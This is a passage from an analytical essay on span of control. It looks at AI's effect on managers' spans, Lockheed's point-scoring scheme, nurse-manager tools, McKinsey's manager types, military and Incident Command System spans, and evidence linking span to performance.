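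Xu and colleagues cite employment studies that fit their model. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), for example, found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by about 9 to 10% within six quarters, while senior employment stayed largely unchanged. The model predicts this drop in juniors per senior in its early stage. But the figures are job counts by seniority, and many senior employees supervise nobody, so the figures are at best indirect evidence about spans.

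### Decisions that still need a person

AI might instead reduce the time a manager spends on each subordinate. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, Farach (2026) assumes AI can do this only for routine coordination. Some decisions still need a person because the work could go in very different directions and nobody can easily try the alternatives first. In a newsroom, AI can draft routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story.

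Write c for the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up. In the simplest version of the model,

c = f + (c₀ − f) ÷ (1 + γK),

where c₀ is the share without AI, f is the part that AI can't reduce, K is the amount of AI, and γ is how effectively it cuts routine work. The largest feasible span is 1 ÷ c. As K grows, the routine part shrinks toward zero and the span approaches 1 ÷ f. If f is zero, the span can grow without limit.

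Harter recommends up to half an hour of conversation a week with each subordinate, and that figure can illustrate the ceiling. Suppose a manager has 24 hours a week for supervision and each subordinate takes 1.2 hours, including half an hour that AI cannot reduce.

| Routine time divided by | Span if AI can reduce all 1.2 hours | Span if half an hour always remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 20 | 20 |
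| 2 | 40 | 28 |
| 5 | 100 | 37 |
| 10 | 200 | 42 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 47 |

The ceiling is 24 ÷ 0.5 = 48. Most of the gain comes early, and the last tenfold increase in the AI's effectiveness adds only five people. Cutting the irreducible half hour to a quarter of an hour would double the ceiling to 96.

This result holds only if each extra subordinate brings more decisions that need a person. If a manager has to spend ten hours a week on decisions for the whole team, regardless of its size, 14 hours remain for everything else. The manager can then keep adding people as long as AI keeps reducing the time each one takes. Farach notes that a fixed obligation therefore can't cap the span by itself. An editor may have to make ten decisions for ten reporters working on separate contested stories, but only one if they are all working on the same story.

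Farach did not measure the irreducible part, and it may change. If a team can easily try two designs and compare the results, nobody has to choose between them in advance, and computation replaces some of the manager's judgment. The paper cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026) that tested AI models on such choices. The models averaged 62.3% accuracy when the deciding evidence was already available and 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. This suggests that some choices are much harder for AI than others, but it doesn't show how much of a manager's time they take.

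The model is about people who manage other people. Farach expects that someone supervising several AI agents may also have to spend effort on each agent, monitoring it and combining its work with the rest. It would take a separate test to find out whether this effort grows in proportion to the number of agents.

### Why the models disagree

In Farach's model, the feasible span widens from the start because AI immediately saves the manager time without changing what subordinates know. In the model by Xu and colleagues, the firm also changes how many workers it hires and how much they need to know, and these changes narrow the span at first. The two results are compatible, since a firm's span could narrow while it adjusts its workforce, then widen until it reaches a ceiling.

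Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive flatter hierarchies and wider spans from another assumption, that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the cost of more skilled people. In their model, a firm replaces a person when AI is cheaper after allowing for the risk of failure. They accept that a different assumption would lead to different results. Theirs is harder to justify where skilled people have to check the AI's work, because their pay is then part of the cost of using it.

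Some evidence shows firms becoming flatter. Farach cites Ewens and Giroud (2025), who studied more than 3,100 American public companies and found that they had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues (2023) found that firms investing in AI moved toward flatter structures, with a smaller share of middle and senior employees. The 2023 study appeared too soon after generative AI became widespread to provide much evidence about that technology's effects. Fewer layers also don't show that the remaining managers have time to direct more subordinates.

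## Scoring a job to set its span: Lockheed's weighted factors and their successors

By the 1960s, writers on management had named many conditions that widen or narrow the feasible span, but none had said how much each should count. Lockheed Missiles and Space Company, an American aerospace manufacturer, tried to weight them with a point system. Its analysts rated a management job on several factors, added up the ratings and looked up a suggested span in a table. Rogers described the scheme in 1972, relying on an account by Harold Stieglitz. Hospitals and consultants have since built comparable schemes.

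### The factors and their points

Lockheed's analysts chose seven factors. Six of them add to the supervisor's burden, and each has five levels.

| Factor | Points at the five levels | Lightest level | Middle level | Heaviest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of functions | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | identical | similar | fundamentally distinct |
| Geographic closeness | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | all together | separate buildings on one site | dispersed areas |
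| Complexity of functions | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | simple and repetitive | some complexity | highly complex and varied |
| Direction and control | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | minimum supervision and training | moderate, periodic supervision | constant close supervision |
| Coordination | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | minimum contact with others | moderate, easily controlled contact | extensive contact that follows no routine |
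| Planning | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | minimum scope | moderate scope | extensive effort without established policies |

Direction and control covers how much of the manager's attention the direct reports need. Coordination is the effort of fitting their work together and aligning it with the rest of the company's. The seventh factor, organizational assistance, reduces the manager's load through help from deputies, staff units and, for first-line supervisors, senior workers who lead a group.

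The total can range from 11 to 55 points. Direction and control contributes up to 15, three times as much as similarity or closeness. These two factors have the smallest weights, although they match two of Gulick's three main variables.

### From score to span

Rogers reproduces the table of suggested spans for middle managers. First-line supervisors get about twice as many subordinates for the same score.

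| Total points | Suggested span |
|---|---|
| 22–24 | 8–11 |
| 25–27 | 7–10 |
| 28–30 | 6–9 |
| 31–33 | 5–8 |
| 34–36 | 4–7 |
| 37–39 | 4–6 |
| 40–42 | 4–5 |

A hypothetical purchasing manager at an engineering firm has direct reports who each buy a different group of parts. Their jobs are similar (3 points), and they work in one building (2). The work is complex and varied (8), they need moderate, periodic supervision (9), and they must stay in close touch with the engineers and each other (8). Planning is moderate (6). The total is 36, which gives a suggested span of four to seven.

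If the buyers gain experience and need one level less supervision, the score for direction and control falls from 9 points to 6. The total falls to 33, and the suggested span becomes five to eight subordinates.

A smaller change can matter just as much if the score is at the edge of a band. If the buyers have their original level of experience but one moves to another building on the same site, closeness rises from 2 points to 3 and the total from 36 to 37. The suggested span drops to four to six, so a manager with seven direct reports has one too many.

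Having an assistant reduces a manager's total by a percentage that depends on the type of assistant. If the purchasing manager gets an assistant who reduces it by 20% (an invented figure), the original total falls from 36 to about 29, and the suggested span rises to between six and nine. This correction helps where an organization chart overstates a manager's span. Rogers repeats Urwick's example of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, where the chart showed 100 buyers reporting to one manager. The manager had four assistants, so five people shared the supervision and the real span was nearer 20.

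The suggested span is roughly 200 divided by the score, since multiplying the middle of each band by the middle of its suggested span always gives between about 185 and 221. For the purchasing manager, 200 ÷ 36 is about 5.6, close to the middle of the suggested range. The table therefore works much like a time budget, as if each manager had 200 points to divide among subordinates and each subordinate took up as many points as the manager's post scores.

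The suggested spans overlap, so the same number of subordinates can suit a wide range of scores. A middle manager with seven direct reports, for example, is within the suggested span at any score from 25 to 36. The table has no suggestion for scores under 22 or over 42, so the easiest and hardest jobs need a separate judgment.

### What happened at Lockheed, and where the numbers came from

Rogers reports that Lockheed had made only limited use of the scheme, but that spans widened in every case and the company needed fewer people. He gives no figures for spans or layers before and after. Lockheed considered the scheme a guide and stressed that choosing and rating the factors took a lot of judgment.

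Wider spans and lower staff numbers show that the units Lockheed examined had started with narrower spans than those suggested in its table, but not that the suggested spans were right. To know whether the change was an improvement, the company would also have had to compare the quality of the work, or how long people waited for a decision, before and after.

The analysts set the points by judging which factors were most critical and testing the results against actual cases. Such a test requires knowing the right span for each case, and nobody had an independent measure of that. A company can use the spans of units it considers well run as a substitute, but a table fitted to those units mainly reproduces their current practice. If they all have narrow spans because of an old company rule, the table will produce narrow spans too.

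Another episode at Sears, also in Rogers, shows how much a unit's span can depend on its manager. The company wanted wide spans in its stores. Some store managers delegated as it wished, while others had put a layer of supervisors between themselves and the departments. Sears swapped the managers, hoping that those who liked narrow spans would keep the structure of their new stores. The managers who delegated removed the supervisors they found, as expected. The others added a layer of supervisors and made the spans narrow again.

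Management attributed this to personality. A store's span changed after the swap, but its score on Lockheed's factors would have stayed about the same, because its departments and location had not changed. A company that fits its points to existing spans is therefore partly measuring its managers' habits. The episode doesn't show which managers ran the better stores.

Fitting the points to more companies would average out some of these habits. Udell's *An Empirical Test of Hypotheses Relating to Span of Control* (1967) had already looked beyond single firms, testing proposed influences on the span of managers in the United States. But comparing factors with current spans, even across many companies, shows only how companies set their spans, and judging whether they set them well requires measuring results.

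### Why adding the points can mislead

Adding points assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are, which is doubtful for distance. Suppose some subordinates work across town, so that each face-to-face meeting adds half an hour of travel for the manager. Someone who needs one meeting a week then takes up an extra half hour, and someone who needs five takes up an extra two and a half hours. Lockheed's scheme adds the same three points in both cases.

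Nelson (1966), in *Management Theory and the Economic Size of Organizations*, held that the difficulty of a manager's job depends on the frequency of contacts and their severity, or how much attention each requires. He considered a progress report fairly undemanding and a meeting that has to end in a decision severe. Because frequency and severity multiply, the load quadruples if contacts become twice as frequent and each takes twice as long, whereas adding the two scores would show only a doubling.

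The factors also overlap. Complex work usually needs more supervision, so it raises a post's score once under complexity and again under direction and control. Complexity therefore counts for more than its weight in the table, though a company could defend the overlap as a way of giving complexity extra weight.

Planning causes a different problem because much of it takes the same time no matter how many people report to the manager. If each subordinate needs two of the manager's 24 weekly hours, spending six hours on planning cuts the span from twelve to nine. If each needs four hours, the span falls from six to four and a half. In both cases, the span shrinks by a quarter. In Lockheed's scheme, however, extra planning adds the same number of points to every post, so it cuts the suggested span by a larger share where the other factors add few points.

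Managers also can't tell from a high score how to fix the problem. Nelson pointed out that subordinates without the authority to act must bring every case the plans don't cover to their supervisor. They would score high on direction and control, just like subordinates who lack skill. Both scores suggest a narrower span, but in the first case the firm could instead give subordinates more authority.

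Nelson therefore concentrated on factors managers can change, such as training, planning and delegation, and left out the complexity of the product. He gave the Catholic Church as an example of a very wide span, which he thought worked because its policies change slowly, its guidelines are elaborate and its clergy train for years. This suggests that a firm with an overloaded manager could first ask which ratings it can lower, before adding another supervisor.

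### Scoring the jobs of nurse managers

Hospitals began scoring jobs after a period of cuts. Morash, Brintnell and Rodger (2005) wrote in *A Span of Control Tool for Clinical Managers* that the shrinking and reorganization of Canadian health care in the late 1990s left fewer clinical managers, many with spans so wide that they struggled to do their jobs. The Ottawa Hospital's tool scores a clinical manager's job on 16 variables, which cover the staff, the running of the unit, and responsibilities outside daily operations, such as committees.

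The Health Management Academy's *Analyzing Span of Control for Frontline Clinical Managers at General Hospital* (2024) explains the scoring. Managers rate themselves from 1 to 4 on each variable, and the tool multiplies each rating by a weight from 2 to 5. The number of staff has the highest weight, 5, so a manager with fewer than 30 people gets 5 points, one with 31 to 70 gets 10, one with 71 to 100 gets 15, and one with more than 100 gets 20. Because the score changes only between these bands, it stays at 10 when staff doubles from 35 to 70 and rises to 15 with the 71st person.

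Lockheed's analysts left the number of subordinates out of the score and used the score to recommend how many a manager should have. The Ottawa tool includes the number of staff in its score, which indicates whether the whole job is too large. A hospital can then reduce the job by taking away a committee or a second unit, without changing the number of staff. This suits nursing, where the Academy cites average headcounts of 50 to well over 100 per manager.

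*Managerial Span of Control* (Merrill, Pepper and Blegen, 2013) compared the Ottawa score with a count of direct reports for 41 nurse managers in nine hospitals and found a moderate positive relationship. Some relationship was inevitable because the score includes the number of staff. The relationship was only moderate, which suggests that the score also reflects differences that a headcount misses, but the comparison doesn't show whether those differences matter.

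The Health Management Academy updated the tool in 2023 after interviews and focus groups with 37 managers. The new version has 20 variables, including violent incidents, absenteeism and the number of trial projects on the unit. In a survey of 1,774 American managers, the average score was 110, with a standard deviation of 19. Managers who worked longer hours scored higher on average:

| Usual hours per week | Average score |
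|---|---|
| Under 40 | 95.8 |
| 40–45 | 101.6 |
| 46–50 | 107.9 |
| 51–55 | 113.8 |
| 56–60 | 116.9 |
| 61–65 | 118.2 |
| Over 65 | 122.6 |

The Academy treats this as validation and reports a nearly perfect fit (R² = 0.954). But the fit is between averages, so it doesn't show how much individuals vary. The averages for managers working 56 to 60 hours and 61 to 65 hours differ by 1.3 points, while individual scores typically differ from the overall average by about 19.

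The Academy also uses the table to infer hours from scores. It tells one health system that managers scoring 118.8 or more typically work over 60 hours a week. This doesn't follow from the table, because although people who work 61 to 65 hours average about that score, many others with the same score may work 50.

Its ranking of the most important variables is also partly circular. It ranks each variable by its share of the average score, and in that health system the number of staff comes first. A variable with a high weight usually has a large share, so the ranking reflects the researchers' choice of weights as well as managers' circumstances. Comparing managers' hours or results across different levels of each variable would be a better test.

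The researchers acknowledge that they did not field-test the new version or check its scores against results on the wards. They therefore did not adopt the part of the Ottawa system for judging whether a score is acceptable. A 2013 study had linked high scores on the original tool to worse outcomes, but that finding cannot validate the new version because its variables and weights are different.

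These tools have also changed what nursing organizations mean by span of control. The American Organization for Nursing Leadership, or AONL (2025), defines it as a workload that depends on the number of direct reports, their characteristics, the supervision they need, the complexity of the work and the manager's own capability. Two managers with 40 direct reports each could then have different spans. This definition covers both the total supervisory load and how much of it the supervisor can handle. AONL's *Nurse Manager Span of Accountability Index* (2025) uses another name, which avoids confusion with span as a count of direct reports. It accounts for unit size, how ill the patients are, the mix of staff, administrative work and available support, much as Lockheed allowed for assistants.

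### McKinsey's five kinds of manager

The consultancy McKinsey sorts managers into types instead of assigning points. Its *How to identify the right ‘spans of control’ for your organization* uses four criteria: how much time managers spend on their own work, how standardized the process is, how varied the direct reports' work is, and how much experience and training that work requires.

| Type | Typical span | Time until a direct report is self-sufficient | Example |
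|---|---|---|---|
| Player/coach | 3–5 | several years | vice president of a function |
| Coach | 6–7 | within a year | customer-analytics manager |
| Supervisor | 8–10 | about six months | accounting manager |
| Facilitator | 11–15 | one to two months | accounts-payable manager |
| Coordinator | 15 or more | a couple of weeks | call-centre manager |

By McKinsey's criteria, the purchasing manager from the earlier example would probably be a coach with a span of six or seven, which is within Lockheed's range of four to seven. If this manager also spent half the week personally negotiating contracts, McKinsey's criteria would suggest a player/coach with three to five direct reports. Lockheed's score would still be 36, because none of its factors covers a manager's own work apart from planning. This is a serious omission, since the median American manager in Gallup's data spends 40% of their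 time on such work.

McKinsey's four criteria also omit how closely subordinates must coordinate their work. Five people with similar, standardized jobs could each work alone or depend on each other every hour. Lockheed, by contrast, gave coordination up to ten points. McKinsey's criteria leave out distance as well, though it matters less where people can settle most things by phone or message.

The criteria can also conflict, as one of McKinsey's examples shows. A senior vice president of finance may do a lot of individual work and handle cases without clear guidelines, which would suggest a span of three to five. But the direct reports are experienced vice presidents who need little help, so McKinsey classes the post as a supervisor, with a span of eight to ten. This seems sensible, but it gives no rule for when one criterion should outweigh another. Lockheed's points at least show how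 much each factor counts, so others can dispute the weights.

The example also shows that the time needed to train a newcomer is a poor guide to how much help the current team needs. Work that takes years to learn keeps a manager busy while people are learning it, but once they have, the manager may be able to direct more people, at least until someone leaves and a replacement has to be trained.

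McKinsey says it developed the types by studying thousands of management jobs. It warns companies against copying competitors' spans, because a structure that suits one strategy may not suit another. But a typical span for each type is also a benchmark, based on similar jobs instead of similar companies. If call-centre managers everywhere have too many direct reports, the typical figure will be too high.

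Its consultants first assign a type to each job in the personnel file, then discuss the result with people who know the work. These discussions can reveal reasons for narrow spans that are unrelated to supervisory load. For instance, some companies make employees managers because they have no other way to promote them. Adding a senior rank without subordinates might help there, but a better scoring scheme wouldn't.

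McKinsey says such reviews typically remove at least one layer and save 10 to 15% of management costs. It sells these reviews and publishes no data with the claim, so the figures are best read as advertising. Even if the savings figure is accurate, it leaves out any extra time that staff spend waiting for the managers who remain.

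## Military command and the Incident Command System

Armies and emergency services need spans of control that still work under the worst conditions, not just in the ordinary week that scoring schemes describe, so both prefer small ones. Armies usually put three to five units under one commander, and American emergency services aim for about five subordinates per supervisor.

### Why armies build in threes to fives

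Rogers attributed the military's narrow spans to its need for tight control and strict lines of authority, especially in battle. He saw no reason to apply the same logic elsewhere.

Units that are moving or in danger take more of a commander's time because information about them goes out of date quickly. Suppose a commander needs a new report from each unit every ten minutes, and each exchange takes two minutes. Five units then take up all of the commander's time. If a bad radio link stretches each exchange to three minutes, the commander can follow only three units. If the units were in barracks and needed to report only once an hour, the commander could follow 30 with two-minute exchanges.

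Enemy fire can also kill or wound the commander. The successor has to find out at once where each unit is and what it is doing, which is quicker with three units than with ten. Armies prepare for this by naming a second in command, such as the sergeant who takes over a platoon from its lieutenant. If no deputy is left, a neighbouring commander may have to take over the units. If each commander had three units, the neighbour would then have six, which is hard but possible, but if each had seven, the neighbour would have fourteen.

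Three similar units also suit a common way of fighting, in which two engage the enemy and the third waits in reserve. With only two units, a commander who wanted a reserve would have to hold back half the force.

The chain below is typical of the U.S. Army's light infantry around 2020. It leaves out staff, headquarters units and temporary attachments.

| Leader | Direct subordinates | Span |
|---|---|---|
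| Fire team leader | 3 soldiers | 3 |
| Squad leader | 2 fire teams | 2 |
| Platoon leader | 3 rifle squads, 1 weapons squad | 4 |
| Company commander | 3 rifle platoons, 1 mortar section | 4 |
| Battalion commander | 3 rifle companies, 1 weapons company | 4 |
| Brigade commander | 3 infantry battalions; cavalry, artillery, engineer and support battalions | 7 |
| Division commander | 3 infantry brigades; aviation, artillery and sustainment formations | 6 |

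From the platoon up, every commander has three infantry units of the same kind. The models of delay predict such even spans for an organization that values speed more than savings on wages. But brigades and divisions add specialized units, so the total span is widest at the top, where Hamilton wanted it to be close to three. The division commander has six subordinates, three of them alike, as in Graicunas's example from the First World War.

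### Orders that state the purpose

A commander can also reduce the load by giving subordinates a goal and letting them decide how to reach it. A subordinate ordered to cross the north bridge at six o'clock has to call for a new order if the enemy has destroyed the bridge. If the order is to reach the far bank by seven and keep the enemy off the ridge, the subordinate can look for another crossing without calling.

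Armies call this approach mission command, and they call the purpose behind an order the commander's intent. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command* (2012) justifies the approach on the grounds that combat requires more decisions than any one person can keep up with. Subordinate leaders often know more than their commander about what is happening around them, and no plan covers every case. The Army replaced this manual with *Mission Command* (2019).

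Knowing the purpose of an order can greatly reduce a commander's load. Suppose four platoon leaders each face six unexpected problems an hour and call their company commander about half of them. At three minutes a call, the twelve calls take 36 minutes of every hour. If knowing the purpose lets each leader settle all but one of the six problems without calling, the calls take 12 minutes.

This is close to the stated aim of the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (*MCDP 6*, 1996), which is to reduce the amount of command and control a force needs. Cooperation among subordinates replaces some instructions from above, provided they show initiative, trust each other and understand the intent the same way. The Corps still lists this doctrine as current.

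Commanders save time in battle by spending time beforehand training their people together, since people who have never trained together are unlikely to interpret an intent the same way. Liu (2025) complained in the *Marine Corps Gazette* that Marine leaders spend time reformatting slides when they should be briefing and preparing their Marines. Liu wanted more decentralization in practice, so the doctrine is a poor guide to how much the Corps delegates. Under mission command, there is also a risk that a leader who misunderstands the purpose won't know to ask about it, and a count of calls doesn't capture that risk.

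Armies still group infantry units in threes, even though the time saved by orders of this kind might allow wider spans. Rogers attributes the grouping to tight control, but that can't be the whole reason, because armies try to loosen control under current doctrine. Commanders probably need the spare time for when the plan fails or a neighbouring commander is killed.

### From the 1970 fires to a national system

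American firefighters adopted similar spans as part of the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard way to organize the response to an emergency. The system was a response to wildfires in southern California. Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 large fires burned half a million acres, destroyed nearly 700 buildings and killed 16 people (Chase, 1980, *FIRESCOPE*).

The fire services were willing to help each other, but nobody had an up-to-date picture of the whole region, so they could not set priorities for scarce crews and engines. The agencies used too many radio frequencies and had different terms, procedures and forms of organization.

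Congress responded in 1971 by funding research. A House subcommittee had recommended $900,000 and wanted the laboratory at Riverside, California, to focus on detecting and mapping fires from the air. Researchers and fire agencies soon concluded that better maps would achieve little unless the agencies could also plan and act together. The resulting programme was FIRESCOPE, short for Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies. Its partners were the U.S. Forest Service, two state agencies and four city and county fire departments.

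FIRESCOPE designed ICS to organize the work at a single fire and a second, linked system to divide resources among several fires. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the partners agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and began limited field tests. They used parts of ICS on several wildfires in 1978. By 1982 they had revised the documents for national use.

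### Three to seven, or one to five

The national manual, *Operational System Description* (1981), sets a range of three to seven subordinates for anyone with emergency management responsibility, with five as a rule of thumb. It makes an exception for crew leaders, who normally have more than five people. The right number within the range depends on the kind of incident, the task, the hazards and the distances between units.

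The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has since taught the rule in several versions. FEMA's *ICS Feature* keeps the range and adds that a span "optimally does not exceed five". Under that wording, spans of three and five are equally optimal.

The 2017 edition of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), the federal framework that includes ICS, set a target of five subordinates per supervisor. FEMA's *NIMS Management*, a training page with the newer wording, calls that ratio optimal. But it adds that "effective incident management frequently necessitates ratios significantly different from this", and leaves the number to the judgement of the people at the incident. The picture on the same page still gives the old range of three to seven.

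The newer text describes practice more accurately but gives less guidance. A supervisor with nine subordinates was clearly outside the old range and had to reorganize or justify the exception, but nine may be acceptable under the new wording. The new wording also weakens the claim that five is optimal, because some other number must be better for incidents that need a very different ratio.

### A fire that grows from 5 units to 60

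ICS keeps spans within the limit by adding supervisors as an incident grows. *Operational System Description* provides several ways to group units:

- A strike team is a set number of units of one kind, such as engines, under a leader. A task force is a temporary mixture, for example an engine, a bulldozer and a hand crew.
- A division covers one area of the incident, and a group covers one function, such as rescue.
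- A branch combines several divisions or groups.

In an invented example, five fire engines arrive at a brush fire and report directly to the incident commander. As more arrive, the commander groups them into strike teams of five. When there are more than five teams, the commander appoints an operations chief to direct the firefighting and groups the teams into divisions. The last column counts everyone from the incident commander to the strike team leaders but leaves out planning and supply staff.

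| Engines | Arrangement | Span of the person directing the firefighting | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all report to the commander | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 strike teams | 2 | 3 |
| 25 | 5 strike teams | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 6 strike teams in 2 divisions | 2 | 10 |
| 60 | 12 strike teams in 4 divisions | 4 | 18 |

The fire has twelve times as many engines as at the start, but nobody has more than five subordinates. This requires 17 extra supervisors and a longer chain of command. A request from an engine to the incident commander now passes through a strike team leader, a division supervisor and the operations chief.

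This fire needs no branches, because the operations chief has only four divisions. If ridges cut the area into six parts, each with two strike teams, the chief would have six divisions and would put three under each of two branch directors. The same 60 engines would then need 22 supervisors, so the number of supervisors depends on the terrain as well as the number of units.

The span drops to two whenever the commander adds a level. FEMA's *ICS Principle* warns that having fewer than three subordinates generally makes operations inefficient, but the manual's own examples go below three. In one, an operations chief with five divisions and groups is about to receive three more, and forms two branches of four. In another, a chief with five units splits them into divisions when two more arrive, although seven would still be within the range. Such a narrow span is useful if the fire doubles in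 size but wasteful if it stops growing.

The manual stresses preparing for growth, because a rapid build-up is hard to manage well when too many units report to one person. The commander has to call for new supervisors before the span becomes too wide. Suppose five engines arrive every 20 minutes and a new supervisor needs 20 minutes to get to the fire and learn the situation. A commander who starts with five engines and calls for help only when the next five arrive will have 15 by the time the help is ready.

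When the fire shrinks, the commander removes the levels again. If 40 of the 60 engines leave, the last four strike teams can report directly to the operations chief, and all four division supervisors can go home. Later the incident commander can take over the operations chief's job too. When a supervisor is overloaded, FEMA's *Lesson 3* also allows for moving subordinates to another supervisor instead of adding a level. This is simpler if a neighbouring division has only two teams.

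The original design allowed at most five branches and 25 divisions. A typical division of five strike teams has at least 131 people, so a full operations section has more than 3,200 on each shift. For a fire that exceeds the limit, the manual calls for either a second operations section, with a deputy incident commander to coordinate the two, or a split into two separate incidents.

### How much evidence supports the ratio

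FEMA's *ICS Principle* supports the range of three to seven subordinates with the phrase "experience has shown", and neither it nor *Operational System Description* gives any measurements. Experienced fire commanders may well know when they have too many units to follow, but they can't easily tell from experience whether the limit is five, six or eight, especially if they have always organized in fives.

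The history of the fires is weak evidence too. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* begins its list of faults from the early 1970s with too many people reporting to one supervisor. Chase, who had helped run the FIRESCOPE research, did not list this among the problems of the 1970 fires, but did list confusion over forms of organization, which could include it. Even if wide spans contributed to the problems, that would show only that the spans in 1970 were too wide.

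Chase also reported a preliminary estimate that the recommended system could save more than 15% of the combined annual cost of fire protection and wildfire losses. The estimate dates from 1974, two years before the first field tests, and covers the entire design, including shared information and radio systems.

The same difficulty affects any after-action report that credits ICS with a success. Agencies that adopted ICS got common terms, a joint plan and a new chain of command along with narrower spans, and a report on one fire cannot separate their effects. Such reports are more useful for detecting failure. If the radio log shows that a division supervisor with eleven units left calls unanswered, the span was too wide at that hour. To find the best ratio, researchers would need many similar incidents with different spans and a measure such as how long crews waited for an answer, which radio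 logs could supply.

Tradition probably explains much of the preference for about five subordinates. ICS took its basic structure from the organization that federal agencies already used for large fires. According to Versaterm's *History of Fire Incident Command in the United States*, veterans of the Second World War had based that organization on their experience of military command. Versaterm sells software to emergency services and isn't a strong historical source, but the account is plausible. Rogers thought that the classical management writers had also taken their limits from military thinking. If so, generals, management writers and fire chiefs agree on about five because they share a tradition, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

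### Why a fire needs spare capacity

Tradition aside, there is still a good argument for narrow spans in emergencies. Calls to a supervisor arrive at irregular times and pile up when several units are in trouble at once. In the example below, calls average two minutes. Each unit usually calls again about 18 minutes after its last call ended, but after only six minutes when the fire flares up. The waiting times come from a standard queueing formula for a fixed group of callers.

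| Units | Supervisor busy, usual conditions | Average wait | Supervisor busy, flare-up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 0.4 minutes | 65% | 1.2 minutes |
| 5 | 48% | 1.0 minutes | 89% | 3.2 minutes |
| 7 | 64% | 1.9 minutes | 98% | 6.3 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 4.0 minutes | almost 100% | 12.0 minutes |

In an office, one supervisor for ten people would be sensible. Staff can do something else during the four minutes they wait for an answer. When questions triple at the end of the month, some can wait until the next day. A second supervisor would cost a salary and save little time.

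At a fire, a crew may call to ask whether its escape route is still open. People could die during a twelve-minute wait, and the supervisor can't postpone the question or bring in a colleague within six minutes. A supervisor with five units is idle half the time in usual conditions, but that idle time keeps the wait near three minutes in a flare-up. It is justified when the possible loss is large and nobody can tell when it will happen.

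The same reasoning explains some of the exceptions to the rule. According to *Command and Management Under NIMS*, wider spans usually occur in lower-risk work or where the units are close together. Waiting does less harm when the risk is low, and a supervisor who can see everyone needs fewer calls. A crew leader working beside a dozen firefighters needs fewer calls even when the work is dangerous.

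Spare capacity does not justify unlimited layers. If every level were as busy as the supervisor with five units in the flare-up, a question passing through three levels would wait almost ten minutes. A fourth level would bring the wait to about 13 minutes, longer than under a single supervisor with ten units. The crew therefore also needs authority to leave without asking.

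## What the evidence says about span and performance

Fire services have never measured the best span for an incident, but researchers have studied how span relates to performance in schools, airlines, hospitals and other organizations. Some found better performance with wide spans, others with narrow ones, and several found no difference.

### Why a medium span might do best

Some disagreement between studies is to be expected if performance first rises and then falls as spans widen, as Meier and Bohte proposed in 2000. The reasoning, as Jacobsen, Hansen and Pedersen explain in *Not too narrow, not too broad* (2023), is that narrowing a span replaces people who do the work with people who manage it, while widening it makes it harder for managers to direct, supervise and coordinate.

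In this invented example, a department can afford 60 people, including supervisors, all on the same pay. Each subordinate a supervisor has lowers the output of everyone in that team by 1%, because the supervisor has less time for each.

| Span | Supervisors | Workers | Output per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 48 | 96% | 46.1 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 91% | 49.1 |
| 14 | 4 | 56 | 86% | 48.2 |
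| 19 | 3 | 57 | 81% | 46.2 |
| 29 | 2 | 58 | 71% | 41.2 |

A researcher who compared spans of 4 and 9 would conclude that wider spans are better. One who compared 9 and 29 would conclude the opposite, and one who compared 4 and 19 would find almost no difference. Total output is also nearly flat around its peak. It changes by only 2% between spans of 9 and 14, and other differences between departments could easily hide that.

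### Sears stores and laboratory groups

James Worthy, an executive at Sears, Roebuck, made a well-known early case for wide spans in 1950. He used the company's employee surveys to argue that morale was better in units with few layers. He thought a manager with many subordinates has to delegate, and that people become more capable when they make their own decisions. But his evidence can't show whether the better morale came from the structure or the manager. When Sears had store managers swap stores, they rebuilt the structures they preferred, so high morale in flat stores may have come from managers who liked to delegate.

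An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people to structures. In 1969, Rocco Carzo and John Yanouzas had groups of fifteen people make business decisions in a laboratory. In the flat groups, one president directed the other fourteen. The tall groups had four levels, and everyone above the lowest level had two subordinates. Both kinds of group took about the same time, but the tall ones made higher profits.

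The times may have been equal because two delays offset each other. Matters passed through more levels in the tall groups, while fourteen people depended on one president in the flat ones. The experiment changed span and the number of levels together, so the tall groups' higher profits may have come from several levels checking each decision rather than from narrow spans. It also compared only spans of two and fourteen, so it doesn't show how groups with spans of five or eight would have done.

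Robert House and John Miner reviewed the research, including studies of small groups, in the same year. They recommended spans of five to ten in most circumstances. Contrary to Hamilton's by-law, they put the wider spans at the top, where they thought varied expertise was most useful. They expected the best span for first-line supervisors to depend on technology.

### Texas schools

The best-known evidence on public organizations comes from Texas, where Meier and Bohte pooled four years of records from 678 school districts, or 2,712 district-years. They first looked for what predicted span of control. The table converts some of their estimates into changes in the number of subordinates. Their diversity measures are zero when everyone is in one category and rise toward 10,000 as people are spread across more categories.

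| Change in the district | Teachers per school administrator | School administrators per central-office administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Students evenly split among three ethnic groups instead of all in one | −0.74 | +0.28 |
| Staff roles 1,000 points more diverse | −2.07 | −0.35 |
| Teaching programmes 1,000 points more diverse | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Teacher turnover ten percentage points higher | −0.27 | no clear change |
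| Teachers with five more years of experience on average | +0.36 | −0.34 |

Larger districts had wider spans at both levels, and this was the clearest relationship. Most of the others were small. Even doubling turnover from its average of about 10% a year would be associated with only 0.25 fewer teachers per administrator.

The analysis probably overstates how much the mix of staff roles affects span, because the two measures partly overlap. Teachers are normally the largest group of staff, so a district with more administrators per teacher automatically has a more even mix of roles.

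Districts with more varied programmes, such as special, bilingual and vocational education, had slightly wider first-line spans. Meier and Bohte suggest that specialist teachers deal with the variety themselves and need less supervision. But the guidelines at the end of their article contradict this finding by recommending narrow first-line spans where production technologies are diverse.

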